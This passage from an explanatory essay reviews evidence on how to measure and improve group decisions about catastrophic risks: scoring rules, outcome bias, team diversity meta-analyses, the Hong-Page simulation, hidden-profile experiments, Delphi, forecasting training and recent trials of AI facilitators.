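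The Brier score also penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) demonstrates. If the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.1%, forecasts of 0% and 0.2% get the same expected score, although underestimating the chance may be much more dangerous than overestimating it.

However, Jewson's alternative penalizes a forecast of zero only after the event has happened. In a record without catastrophes, a forecaster who considered them impossible has the best possible likelihood. No scoring rule can make up for missing events. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, compared two forecasts of the chance of an earthquake in each of 10,000 places and times, one of 0.1% and one a third as large. With either the Brier score or a score based on the logarithm of the likelihood,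 they could prefer the higher forecast only if more than 12 earthquakes occurred and the lower one only if fewer than 2 did. If the higher forecast were right, more than 12 earthquakes would occur only about one time in five, so even 10,000 cases would usually not be enough to tell the two forecasts apart.

A better plan is to ask forecasters about common events that matter to the decision, such as whether a second sensor will confirm a warning or whether an AI model will fail a given safety evaluation. If the true chances are around 50%, about 200 independent questions are enough to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is always 20 percentage points too high, with the same 5% significance level and 80% power.

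Forecasters should not choose their own questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), which analyses forecasts from a public website, points out that users could improve their scores by picking easy questions. They could also wait until the answer was nearly obvious. *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* dealt with this by giving late starters the other forecasters' median score for the days they had missed.

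Even with good questions, skill at predicting common events may not extend to catastrophes, and there are too few catastrophes to find out. A body can also estimate a risk correctly and still make a poor choice about it.

### Expert ratings and outcome bias

Experts can read the record of a decision and rate the decision directly, as some scholars have done for past international crises. Ratings can reflect things that are hard to count, such as whether a leader considered how an adversary would interpret a threat. But experts usually know the outcome, which may affect how they judge decisions made without that knowledge.

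*Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports five experiments on whether people judge a decision by how it turned out. In the first, 20 students rated the thinking behind 15 medical decisions, from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have an operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician chose to operate. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all the matched cases, the average difference was 0.70. It might have been larger if the students had not seen both versions of each case, because many remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

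The other four experiments dealt with possible explanations:

- *A good outcome draws attention to the arguments in favour.* In the second experiment, 41 students also rated the importance of each argument. The outcome affected these ratings when a physician chose surgery, but not when the patient did or when the decision was about a test. This explanation therefore covers only some of the bias.
- *Students suspect that the decision maker knew more.* In the third, 40 students judged choices between gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel, where there was nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, a man who took an 80% chance of $300 instead of a certain $200 got 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Decisions also got higher ratings when the rejected option would have turned out badly.
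- *Students think that outcomes should count.* In the fourth, Baron and Hershey used ratings only from people who said that outcomes should not count. These people still gave higher ratings after good outcomes, and expected the successful physicians to be more competent in future.
- *Seeing both versions suggests that the outcome matters.* In the fifth, each of 111 students saw only one outcome. Another student had chosen twice between a pack with equal numbers of red and black cards and a pack with unknown numbers, and a red card won money for both of them. After two wins, most of the students who changed their minds were more willing to let that person choose for them again, and after two losses most were less willing.

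In one version of the card game, the student started with the unknown pack and then switched. Switching makes sense after a losing black card, which suggests that the pack has few red ones, but not after a winning red card. People still trusted the winners more, even though the losers had made the better decision.

These were small studies of students, but a larger one confirmed the main result. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, gave the heart case to 692 people online, each of whom read only one ending. The average rating was 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. This difference is harder to interpret because only 44 of the participants said that outcomes should not count, whereas seven of the eight students whom Baron and Hershey asked in their first experiment said so. Many of the others may have had a different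 idea of what makes a decision good. Those 44 also showed the bias, though with so few people its size is uncertain. Aiyer and colleagues also warn that they tested only one scenario.

A difference of 1.1 points on a seven-point scale is big enough to make a useless reform look good. Suppose, purely by luck, decisions turn out well 90% of the time in reformed bodies and 70% of the time in the others. If experts were as biased as these participants, they would rate the reformed bodies about 0.2 points higher.

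Outcome bias is especially misleading for catastrophic risks, because reckless decisions usually turn out well. A leader who takes a 5% risk of nuclear war to win a minor dispute will avoid war nineteen times out of twenty, and experts who know that war was avoided may praise the leader's nerve.

Judging a decision by its outcome is sometimes reasonable. Baron and Hershey accept that a judge who knows only that a space shuttle exploded can sensibly start by guessing that someone made a bad decision. The outcome becomes irrelevant once the judge has all the information that the decision maker had. Records of real crises are incomplete, so experts who let the outcome influence their ratings are not necessarily irrational. But a researcher cannot tell how much of that influence is fair inference and how much is bias.

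The best way to keep experts from judging a decision by its outcome is to give them only the information available at the time. This is easy with fictional or obscure cases, but experts on nuclear weapons will recognise the Cuban missile crisis and know how it ended. With fictional cases, the researcher can also measure the bias directly by giving half of the experts a good ending and half a bad one, then comparing their judgements.

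### Checklists and planted errors

A process checklist avoids outcome bias because the observer records only what the body did. The observer might check whether members gave their views before the leader spoke, considered at least three options and heard a case against the favoured plan. A checklist needs few resources and can be used even when a body makes only one decision a year.

However, a checklist is a valid measure only if the listed steps help, which may be what the study is meant to test. If a reform requires every committee to appoint a critic and the checklist awards a point for having one, the reform will raise the score whether or not decisions improve. The critic may also be a harmless dissenter whom the leader includes for show. A better item would record whether the body changed its plan or looked for new evidence after a criticism, although even this would not show that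 the change was an improvement.

When researchers plant errors, such as the false assumptions in the fictional nuclear plan described earlier, they know the right answer. They can plant as many errors as the study needs, so they don't have to rely on rare events. As in that exercise, the score should also give credit for accepting true statements, so that a group cannot do well by rejecting everything. Planted errors reveal less about dangers that nobody has thought of, because the researchers must think of each error before planting it.

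Using several measures can expose the faults of each. If a reform raises checklist scores but groups find no more planted errors, members are probably completing the checklist without checking more carefully. But each added measure also raises the chance that a useless reform will appear to work. If a reform does nothing and a researcher tests five independent measures at the 5% level, the chance that at least one shows a statistically significant difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The researcher should therefore choose the main measure before seeing any results.

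## Judging the evidence on who sits in the group

Most of the evidence on membership comes from ordinary workplaces, because there are far more of them than nuclear or biosafety committees. Researchers have also used mathematics and simulations to study when a diverse group should outperform a group of the most able individuals. Neither kind of evidence is about catastrophes, so its usefulness here depends on how well it applies to decisions about catastrophic risk.

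### What hundreds of workplace studies found

A *meta-analysis* combines the results of many studies. In *The relationship between team diversity and team performance*, Wallrich, Opara and colleagues (2024) combined 2,638 results from 615 reports, more than four times as many results as any of the eleven earlier meta-analyses they list. A journal accepted their plan before they began collecting data, so they could not choose an analysis because it gave a more exciting answer. They searched in 13 languages and asked researchers for unpublished findings. They excluded pairs, teams of more than 25 and most groups of students.

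They measured the link between diversity and performance by a *correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when neither tends to rise or fall with the other. They decided in advance that a correlation below 0.1 would be too small to matter. That is a low bar. If diversity and performance both follow a bell curve, the share of teams with above-median diversity that also perform above the median is:

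½ + arcsin(*r*) ÷ π

With a correlation (*r*) of 0.1, a team above the median in diversity would also be above the median in performance about 53 times in 100 (0.5 + 0.1002 ÷ 3.1416 = 0.532), compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. The actual average correlations were smaller than 0.1.

| Kind of diversity | Most common measures | Average correlation | Range expected to hold 80% of true correlations | Times in 100 that a team of above-median diversity performs above the median |
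|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic | Gender, age | 0.014 | −0.18 to 0.21 | 50.4 |
| Cognitive | Level of education, subject of degree | 0.020 | −0.17 to 0.21 | 50.6 |
| Job-related | Time in the job, department | 0.042 | −0.15 to 0.23 | 51.3 |

All three averages were statistically distinguishable from zero and clearly below 0.1. But the wide ranges show that diversity went with noticeably better performance in some settings and noticeably worse performance in others. For example, one study of American federal agencies linked ethnic diversity to better performance, and another linked it to worse performance.

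Wallrich and colleagues could explain only a little of this variation. Cognitive and job-related diversity had a somewhat more positive link with performance in complex work. The average correlation was 0.058 for research and development teams and 0.020 for other teams, and the gap between creative and other results was almost the same. Diversity also did slightly better in countries where people are less willing to accept unequal power, perhaps because junior members speak up more. Neither how closely members worked together nor how long they had been a team made a consistent difference. The averages for complex and creative work were still below 0.1, and "complex" was defined broadly, by the education or expertise the work required, so that it included professional sport.

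The published literature probably overstates the benefits of diversity. Articles that tested a hypothesis about diversity reported stronger links than articles that only recorded it. For demographic diversity, significant negative correlations seemed to be only about a third as likely to be published as significant positive ones, although this estimate is very uncertain. The true average correlation for demographic diversity may therefore be below 0.014.

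These results count against the simple claim that more diverse teams perform better. They are less informative about Reitmann's claim that diversity helps only when leaders also change how the team works. Wallrich and colleagues had planned to check whether diversity helps more when members feel safe speaking up, or when the organisation values their differences, but too few studies had recorded either condition. The "cognitive" category consists largely of differences in schooling, which are a poor measure of the different ways of thinking that Cremer and Kemp want. The evidence on differences in personality and intelligence was inconclusive.

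A correlation can also miss a curved relationship. If moderately mixed teams did best, and uniform and very mixed teams both did worse, the correlation could be close to zero. Of 534 English-language reports, only 33 tested for a curved relationship, and only one of those properly tested whether performance eventually fell as teams became more mixed.

Correlations also don't establish cause. If struggling companies were more likely to appoint varied boards, those boards could be helping even though the correlation was near zero. Wallrich and colleagues reply that a strong effect should still produce a noticeable correlation. This is reasonable, because a confounder would have to cancel the effect across many industries and countries, but a modest effect could stay hidden. Random assignment would deal with the problem, as it does where courts assign judges to cases at random. But experiments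 were rare in this data, and most took place in artificial laboratory settings.

### More division, but no clear gain in shared information

The usual explanation for such small averages is that the benefit and the harm Reitmann describes offset each other. Psychologists call the fuller use of members' information *information elaboration*, and the split into "us" and "them" *social categorization*. If this explanation were right, a reformer could hope to keep the first effect and suppress the second.

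In *It's about the process, not the product*, Traylor, Dinh and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with 406 results from 38,304 teams. Demographically diverse teams showed more social categorization, but the data did not support a link between demographic diversity and information elaboration. Demographic diversity may therefore have no hidden benefit that better leadership could bring out.

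This is a problem for Reitmann's theory, which depends on demographically mixed teams sharing information better. Advocates can no longer treat that effect as established. The theory could still be right, because failing to find a link doesn't show that none exists, and the controlled experiments Reitmann cites may have detected an effect that is hard to see in ordinary workplaces.

Wallrich and colleagues found that demographically diverse teams perform very slightly better on average. If diversity only divided teams, they should perform slightly worse. For gender, they suggest that recruitment may explain the result. An employer who stops overlooking women chooses from a larger pool and can hire more capable people, even if mixing men and women does nothing in itself. The exercise with nuclear officials described earlier would not show this benefit, because it matches the groups on experience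 and knowledge, but a real reform could still produce it.

### The argument that diversity can beat ability

Cremer and Kemp's claim that diverse groups judge better relies on a different kind of evidence, a simulation. Hong and Page simulated solvers looking for high values among 2,000 random numbers arranged in a circle, and published the results in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Each solver had three different step sizes from 1 to 12, such as (1, 4, 11). It looked that many places ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its three steps led to one. In a group, each solver started where the previous one had stopped, and the search ended when no solver could find a higher value.

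Hong and Page compared the ten solvers that scored best on their own with ten chosen at random. Over 50 trials, the best ten reached an average value of 92.6 and the random ten reached 94.5. When the solvers' rules could use numbers up to 20, which allowed more variety, the random group's lead grew from 2.0 points to 2.6.

The group of best solvers lost to the randomly chosen group because its members were alike. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019) repeated the simulation in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* and listed the nine best rules for several sets of random values. In one set, all nine rules contained both 4 and 12, so the solvers tended to get stuck in the same places. Choosing solvers at random also gave up little ability, since in a run that Hong and Page describe, the best solver scored 87.3 alone and the worst scored 84.3.

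Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which has these main assumptions:

- All solvers agree on how good each solution is, and none ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver always finds the best solution.
- Whenever the group has not reached the best solution, some solver can improve on the current one.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

This example, simplified from Romaniega's *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023), shows how the theorem works. Four solutions, A, B, C and D, are worth 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. One solver can improve A to B and C to D, but gets stuck at B. Another can only improve B to C. If each starting point is equally likely, the first solver averages 75 points alone and the second about 69. Together they always reach D and score 100. Two copies of the first solver still average 75, because both get stuck at B.

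### Thompson's criticism and the replies

Thompson (2014), in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. Suppose there are six different solvers, with unlimited copies of each. Fifty picked at random will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always find the best solution together. If we instead pick 10,000 at random and keep the best fifty, they will almost certainly all be copies of the best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The random group does better, but no employer chooses between applicants this way. Real people with the same training also don't act like copies of each other; ten painters, for example, would not all paint the same wall.

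Thompson also found a missing assumption, that no two solutions are equally good. She argued that the simulation shows the benefits of randomness. She built groups that were as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's measure, and all of them did worse than the median of 200 random groups.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, rejects most of these criticisms as incorrect, misleading or irrelevant, but sees value in Thompson's discussion of randomness. Grim and colleagues think the missing assumption is easy to add. When they repeated the simulation, nine randomly chosen solvers beat the nine best for 976 of 1,000 sets of random values. They also report that some diverse groups regularly beat random ones, so Thompson's result may depend on how she measured diversity. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* likewise defends diversity as the explanation and calls for clearer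 ways to measure it.

The simulation result is therefore real, but Grim and colleagues raise a more serious problem with applying it to experts. Because the values are random, a solver that does best on one set is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. The "best" solvers are just the luckiest, whereas an expert on missile warnings should be good at judging the next warning too. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, so that skill could carry over from one problem to another, groups of experts typically beat more diverse groups. The result also depended on how the solvers worked together and how many rules were available. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, another repeat of Hong and Page's work, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when.

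According to *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* (2015), the theorem's assumptions also cannot all hold when there are only two options, such as launching or waiting. The theorem assumes that some solver can move from the worse option to the better one, and that no solver ever moves the other way. That solver would always find the right answer, but the theorem also assumes that no solver always does. A varied group might still choose better for some other reason. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* simulated choices between two options and found that diversity mattered more under some conditions and ability under others.

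The argument applies better when a group has many possible answers to search through, as when officials spend a year drafting strike options. Even then, the officials may disagree about what makes an option good, and a persuasive member can talk the others into a worse one. Hong and Page limit their claim to differences in how people approach problems.

### Does a group have an intelligence of its own?

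People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern that psychologists attribute to general intelligence. In 2010 the psychologist Anita Woolley and her colleagues reported in *Science* that groups show the same pattern. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources. A single statistical factor, which they called *collective intelligence*, accounted for over 40% of the variation in the groups' scores.

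A group's collective intelligence was only weakly related to its members' individual intelligence. It was more closely related to how well they could read emotions from photographs of people's eyes and how evenly they shared the conversation. Groups with more women also scored higher, largely because the women were better at reading emotions. If this is right, a reformer should worry less about appointing the cleverest people and more about choosing members who read emotions well and stopping anyone from dominating the discussion.

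Later researchers have disagreed about both the factor and its causes. In 2017 Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson re-examined the published evidence and argued that it gave little support to a single general factor. That year Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta also reported new experiments in which members' own intelligence explained most of the differences between groups. Christoph Riedl, Woolley and others replied in 2021 with an analysis of more than 1,300 groups. They again found a general factor, and how members worked together predicted it better than individual skill did. Their analysis used much more data than the original study, but it is not fully independent because Woolley took part in both.

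In a separate meta-analysis, *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness*, Qu (2024) found that members' cognitive ability had the most robust link with how well teams did their tasks, whether Qu used the average, highest or lowest score in the team. The links with personality were fairly small. A reformer therefore has no good reason to give up much ability for smoother conversation, though the two need not conflict.

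### From work teams to catastrophic risks

About 43% of the data Wallrich and colleagues collected covered top management teams. These teams resemble the leadership of an AI company, but studies often judge them by the company's finances, for which the average correlation was only 0.011. Profits depend on much besides managers' decisions, so even a real improvement in those decisions might barely affect them. Research and development teams are a better guide to groups that write strike options or design safeguards, because both kinds of group need many ideas. None of this evidence closely resembles a ten-minute emergency conference, though experiments in which groups handle fictional foreign-policy crises come closer.

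Members of catastrophic-risk bodies have also passed through unusually strict selection. If all the remaining candidates are very able, choosing the slightly abler of two gains little, and a candidate with different knowledge may add more. But the same selection may also have removed differences in thinking, as Flournoy's remark about nuclear policy suggests.

Measuring what a candidate adds would therefore be better than inferring it from gender, age or degree. Suppose a panel finds 12 of the 20 errors planted in a report. One candidate, working alone, finds 10, all of which the panel had already found. Another finds only six, but the panel missed three of them. The second candidate would be more useful to the panel despite finding fewer errors, provided that the panel listens.

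The threshold of 0.1 is also unsuitable for rare disasters. Suppose that the quality of a group's decisions follows a bell curve and that the worst one in 1,000 is a disaster. If diversity caused a correlation of 0.1, making the group more diverse by one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) would improve its average decision by 0.1 standard deviations. Diversity might also make the quality of decisions more variable, for instance because some mixed groups work very well and others fall out. The number of disasters per 1,000 decisions would be:

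- average 0.1 standard deviations better, same spread: 0.7
- same average, spread 10% wider: 2.5
- average 0.1 standard deviations better, spread 10% wider: 1.9

An improvement too small for Wallrich and colleagues to count as substantial could thus prevent almost three disasters in ten. With a slightly wider spread, the same improvement would come with nearly twice as many disasters. The exact numbers depend on the bell curve, which may describe extreme mistakes poorly. But researchers cannot tell from a correlation with average performance which of these cases is real, so a study of a catastrophic-risk body should also record how often each group makes a very bad decision.

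## Judging the evidence on how the group works

A group's procedure is easier to study than its membership, because experimenters can randomly assign procedures to groups of similar people. Psychologists have done this since 1985, mostly with a task called the *hidden profile*, in which members can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each of them holds alone.

### A hidden profile with nine facts

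Suppose three officials must choose between two plans for containing an outbreak, and the plans have nine equally important advantages between them. Plan B has three, which all the officials know. Plan A has six, but each official knows only two of them, which the others don't know.

| Facts considered | Advantages of A | Advantages of B | Better plan on these facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official's own | 2 | 3 | B |
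| Only those that all three know | 0 | 3 | B |
| All nine | 6 | 3 | A |

If the officials voted immediately, they would unanimously and wrongly choose B. They all lack most of the case for A, so their errors are correlated and the jury theorem gives no reason to trust their vote. Giving more weight to confident members would not help either, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows with a similar example about a criminal suspect.

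Discussion helps only if the private facts come up, and they are less likely to come up than the shared ones. Suppose each official independently has a 30% chance of mentioning each fact they know. A fact that all three know then comes up 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³), and a private fact only 30% of the time. On average the group hears about 2.0 of B's three advantages and 1.8 of A's six. It also hears B's advantages repeated, because several people can raise the same one.

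Repetition can mislead people even when they have been told to ignore it. Fiedler, Hofferbert and Wöllert (2018), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks*, described applicants for a room in a shared flat. One had six good points and two bad ones, and another had three of each. People who were given each point once rated the first applicant 60 out of 100 and the second 46. Another 84 people, each listening alone, heard a recording that repeated some of the second applicant's good points and the first one's bad points. Those given no warning rated the two applicants 55 and 56. Those told to ignore repetitions did no better, rating them 55 and 60. A chair who merely reminds members not to be swayed by repetition may therefore achieve little.

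Real groups can have the same problem. *Making better decisions in groups* gives the example of a grant panel whose members have different expertise but talk mainly about what they all understand, such as the applicant's track record.

### How much sharing information matters

*Information Sharing and Team Performance* (Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch, 2009) combined 72 studies of 4,795 groups. The average correlation between sharing information and performance was 0.42, corrected for imprecise measurement. By the formula used earlier for diversity, a team above the median in sharing would also perform above the median about 64% of the time. The correlation was 0.50 for sharing facts that only one member had, and 0.32 for talking openly in general.

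These figures are far larger than those for diversity, but there are three reasons to discount them. First, the correlation was only 0.21 in the eight studies that measured performance objectively, such as by profits or simulation scores, compared with 0.51 in the four that relied on people's opinions of the team. People who enjoyed a discussion may think better of its results. Second, a group can't solve a hidden profile without sharing information, so the task itself creates part of the correlation. On other tasks the correlation was weaker, at 0.36 to 0.37, though still substantial. Third, groups shared more when more of their members could have found the right answer alone, so able members may explain both the sharing and the success.

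Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch also found that teams shared more information when their members were alike (a correlation of 0.22). This conflicts with Reitmann's expectation that mixed teams share more, although the studies usually measured similarity in job or knowledge rather than in gender or race. Groups with a structured discussion, such as an instruction to review all the information before deciding, shared more than groups without one (0.41), which is more encouraging for reformers.

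In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod published a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, covering 3,189 groups. Groups were eight times less likely to find the best option when its advantages were scattered among the members than when every member had all the facts. They also mentioned far more of the shared facts than of the private ones. Adding people would not obviously help. According to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, which reviews this work, larger groups talk for longer but spend more of the discussion on what everybody already knows.

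The problem also isn't just a lack of effort. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid people for choosing the best candidate, but their groups still chose correctly less often than they would have by guessing.

### Private judgements before discussion

The easiest remedy is for members to write down their judgement and reasons before anyone speaks. This takes a few minutes, stops the first speaker from setting everyone else's answer, and leaves a record of who disagreed.

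This is not enough on a hidden profile, since all three officials in the example would write "B". In an experiment reported in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), every member privately chose one of three job candidates before the discussion. Only 33% of the groups that got no further help then agreed on the best candidate.

Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt reported in 2010 that people who learned the other members' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts and made worse decisions. A chair should therefore collect members' judgements first, have them go through the facts, and only then reveal who preferred what.

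### Real dissent

Written judgements are more useful when they differ. In 2006 Schulz-Hardt, Mojzisch and three colleagues gave 135 groups of three a hidden profile with four job candidates. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever chose the best candidate. Groups whose members disagreed at first chose the best candidate more often, even when every member was initially wrong, and they did better still if one member already supported that candidate. Disagreement helped mainly by making groups discuss the candidates more thoroughly.

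*How to achieve synergy in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt and Mojzisch, 2012) argues that a group can fail because it discusses too little or because its discussion is one-sided, and that it can make either mistake again when it weighs what it has heard. Dissent helps most with the amount of discussion, so the group may still need something else to help it weigh the facts fairly.

A leader cannot order real dissent and has to find people who already disagree, so this remedy partly changes the group's membership. It may not require visible diversity, because three people with identical backgrounds are enough if they favour different plans. Dissent makes meetings longer and carries some risk for the dissenter, whom a leader can easily remove, as Johnson did when he excluded Humphrey.

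### An appointed devil's advocate

If nobody disagrees, the leader can appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to attack the favoured plan. The group then answers the criticisms or changes the plan. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) compared this procedure with free discussion. Groups with an advocate made better decisions but had more personal conflict. Waddell and colleagues warn that the conflict could make a good decision harder to carry out, so they recommend the technique only for teams used to constructive criticism. Groups need the technique most when the facts point more strongly to the wrong option, but Waddell and colleagues expect it to help less in those cases.

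An appointed critic seems to work less well than a sincere one. In 2002 Schulz-Hardt, Eva Jochims and Dieter Frey tested both on 201 employees and managers in groups of three. People who favour a plan tend to look for information that supports it, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues had found in 2001 that a sincere dissenter prompted more and better ideas than someone playing the part. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that advocates argue superficially for things they don't believe, which may be one reason for the difference. Listeners may also dismiss criticism they know to be an act.

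Appointing a devil's advocate is still worth considering for a body with a few days to decide, because the leader of any group can do it. But a reformer should not count the appointment as success, for the same reasons that process checklists are unreliable.

### Anonymous rounds of estimates

The *Delphi method* removes face-to-face pressure. A facilitator asks each member separately for an estimate and the reasons for it, sends everyone an anonymous summary, and asks again. After a few rounds, the facilitator takes the average or the median as the group's answer. The other members don't know which estimate came from the most senior member, and people can change their minds without losing face.

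In a 1999 review of the experiments, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi was more accurate than a simple average of separate estimates in twelve comparisons, less accurate in two and tied in two. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. These counts favour Delphi but do not show how large the gains were, and Rowe and Wright found no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

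A later experiment, published by Andreas Graefe and Scott Armstrong in 2011, was less encouraging. They asked 227 people ten factual questions whose answers were percentages. Delphi was more accurate than the average of people's separate estimates, but across all ten questions it was not significantly more accurate than a face-to-face meeting, and people preferred meeting in person. The task did not divide the knowledge among the members, so the experiment did not test whether groups using Delphi can solve a hidden profile.

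That probably depends on whether the facilitator circulates reasons as well as numbers. If the three officials in the example exchanged only their choices, each would learn that the others also preferred B and become more confident in the mistake. If each also listed the two advantages of A that only he or she knew, the first summary would contain all nine facts.

Delphi usually takes days or weeks, and it needs a facilitator who summarises fairly. It could suit officials who spend a year drafting strike options, or a company deciding whether its safeguards are adequate, but it is too slow for responding to a missile warning.

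### Training and teamwork in forecasting tournaments

The best large experiment on procedure comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that US intelligence began funding in 2011. Five university groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and to work alone or in teams.

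*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports the tournament's first two years. Training taught people to start with how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Team members shared information and discussed their reasons online, but each gave a separate forecast. Both training and teamwork made forecasts more accurate. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) covers more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 of the participants on 199 events. Pharmacy Times' news report on that paper, *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*, put the teams' advantage at about 10%. The training took less than an hour, and *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) found that it improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of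 four years.

A 10% improvement in a Brier score is modest but useful. A forecaster who always gives the likelier answer a 72% chance, and is right 72% of the time, scores about 0.20. To reach 0.18, the forecaster would have to give that answer about a 76% chance and be right about 76% of the time.

The project also put the top 2% of first-year forecasters into elite teams, which did better still. Because these forecasters were selected for their performance rather than assigned at random, the elite teams' lead mixes the effect of who was in the team with the effect of working together. The comparison of ordinary teams with individuals is much better evidence about process because forecasters were randomly assigned to work in teams or alone.

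These teams probably did well where hidden-profile groups so often fail because they had months rather than minutes, could look up what they did not know, learned from their scores when they had been wrong, and never had to settle on one answer. Few bodies that deal with catastrophic risks have all these advantages, and a body that makes one decision a year will get hardly any feedback. But officials could practise predicting the common events described earlier, such as whether a second sensor will confirm a warning, and an hour of training costs almost nothing.

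### Adding an AI system to the discussion

Two recent randomised experiments added a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) to groups solving a hidden profile. In both, the model could help run the discussion but did not have the facts about the options, so it could not give the group the answer.

*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) found that groups with an AI facilitator shared more information but did not make better decisions. In the experiment, 281 groups of five were asked to choose a city for a sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw a message telling them to share what they knew, some had a human facilitator, and some had OpenAI's GPT-4o, which posted every 90 seconds to draw out quiet members and keep track of the pros and cons. The AI groups mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than unaided groups. Every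 member contributed something new in 61% of the AI groups, compared with 39% of unaided ones. But only 23% of the AI groups chose the best city, compared with 31% of unaided groups and 30% of those with a human facilitator. These differences in choosing the best city could easily be due to chance.

The groups went wrong in weighing the facts they had heard. If the AI groups had just added up the good and bad points raised in their own discussions, 63% would have chosen the best city. Facts about the city that everyone had initially favoured were more strongly related to the final choice than facts about the other cities. A procedure that only gets members to share facts may therefore fail, and one that requires them to list and count those facts before choosing might do better.

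The second experiment, by Córdova and colleagues, had a more positive main result. Groups of three chose among the job candidates with no AI, with an AI that wrote privately to each member, or with one that wrote to the whole group. After new messages, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or play devil's advocate, and it intervened only if one of the scores was high enough. Without AI, 33% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 57% with either kind of AI.

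However, a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so anything that produced more agreement could raise the score. Córdova and colleagues report that the odds of a unanimous vote for *any* candidate were 4.11 times as high with the private AI and 4.75 times as high with the shared one. Those ratios, together with the number of correct groups, imply the following results:

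| Final vote | No AI | Private AI | Shared AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the best candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
| Unanimous for a worse candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Total groups | 46 | 46 | 46 |

Unanimous groups were right 65% of the time without AI (15 of 23) and 69% of the time with it (52 of 75). Most of the improvement therefore came from more groups reaching agreement. Agreement on the wrong candidate also became slightly more common, though that increase could be due to chance. The AI may still have improved some people's judgement, since groups with the shared AI mentioned 2.3 of the six private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in unaided groups. But for a body whose unanimous mistakes are the most dangerous, the number of groups that agreed on the wrong candidate matters as much as the number that agreed on the right one.

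The two experiments also differed in how much disagreement they began with. In the first, all five members' information favoured the same wrong city. In the second, each member's information favoured a different candidate, and one member's favoured the best. The 2006 experiment on dissent suggests that groups like the second are much easier to help. The second experiment also used a newer model and a different intervention, so nobody can yet say which difference mattered.

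The AI did not change how well people thought they had done in either experiment. Members reported high levels of success even in the first experiment, where most groups chose the wrong city. A company would therefore learn little about accuracy by asking its committee whether an AI facilitator had helped.

Confidence did change in studies where people took advice from an AI instead of having it run a discussion. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast Nvidia's share price. Those who then consulted ChatGPT became more optimistic, overconfident and less accurate, while those who talked to colleagues became more cautious and more accurate. Everyone forecast the same share, so the optimists might have looked like the better forecasters if its price had risen sharply.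 In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people grew more confident when a panel of AI advisers agreed and less confident when it was divided. The added confidence could be misplaced, because AI systems built in similar ways may share the same errors.

An AI devil's advocate might avoid some of the personal difficulties of a human one. A junior participant in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) felt less isolated because "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But another wondered whether it was worth the effort if the decision came out the same. Replacing all the human members with AI would not solve the problem of combining scattered facts, since all-AI groups also fail to do this, according to *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025).

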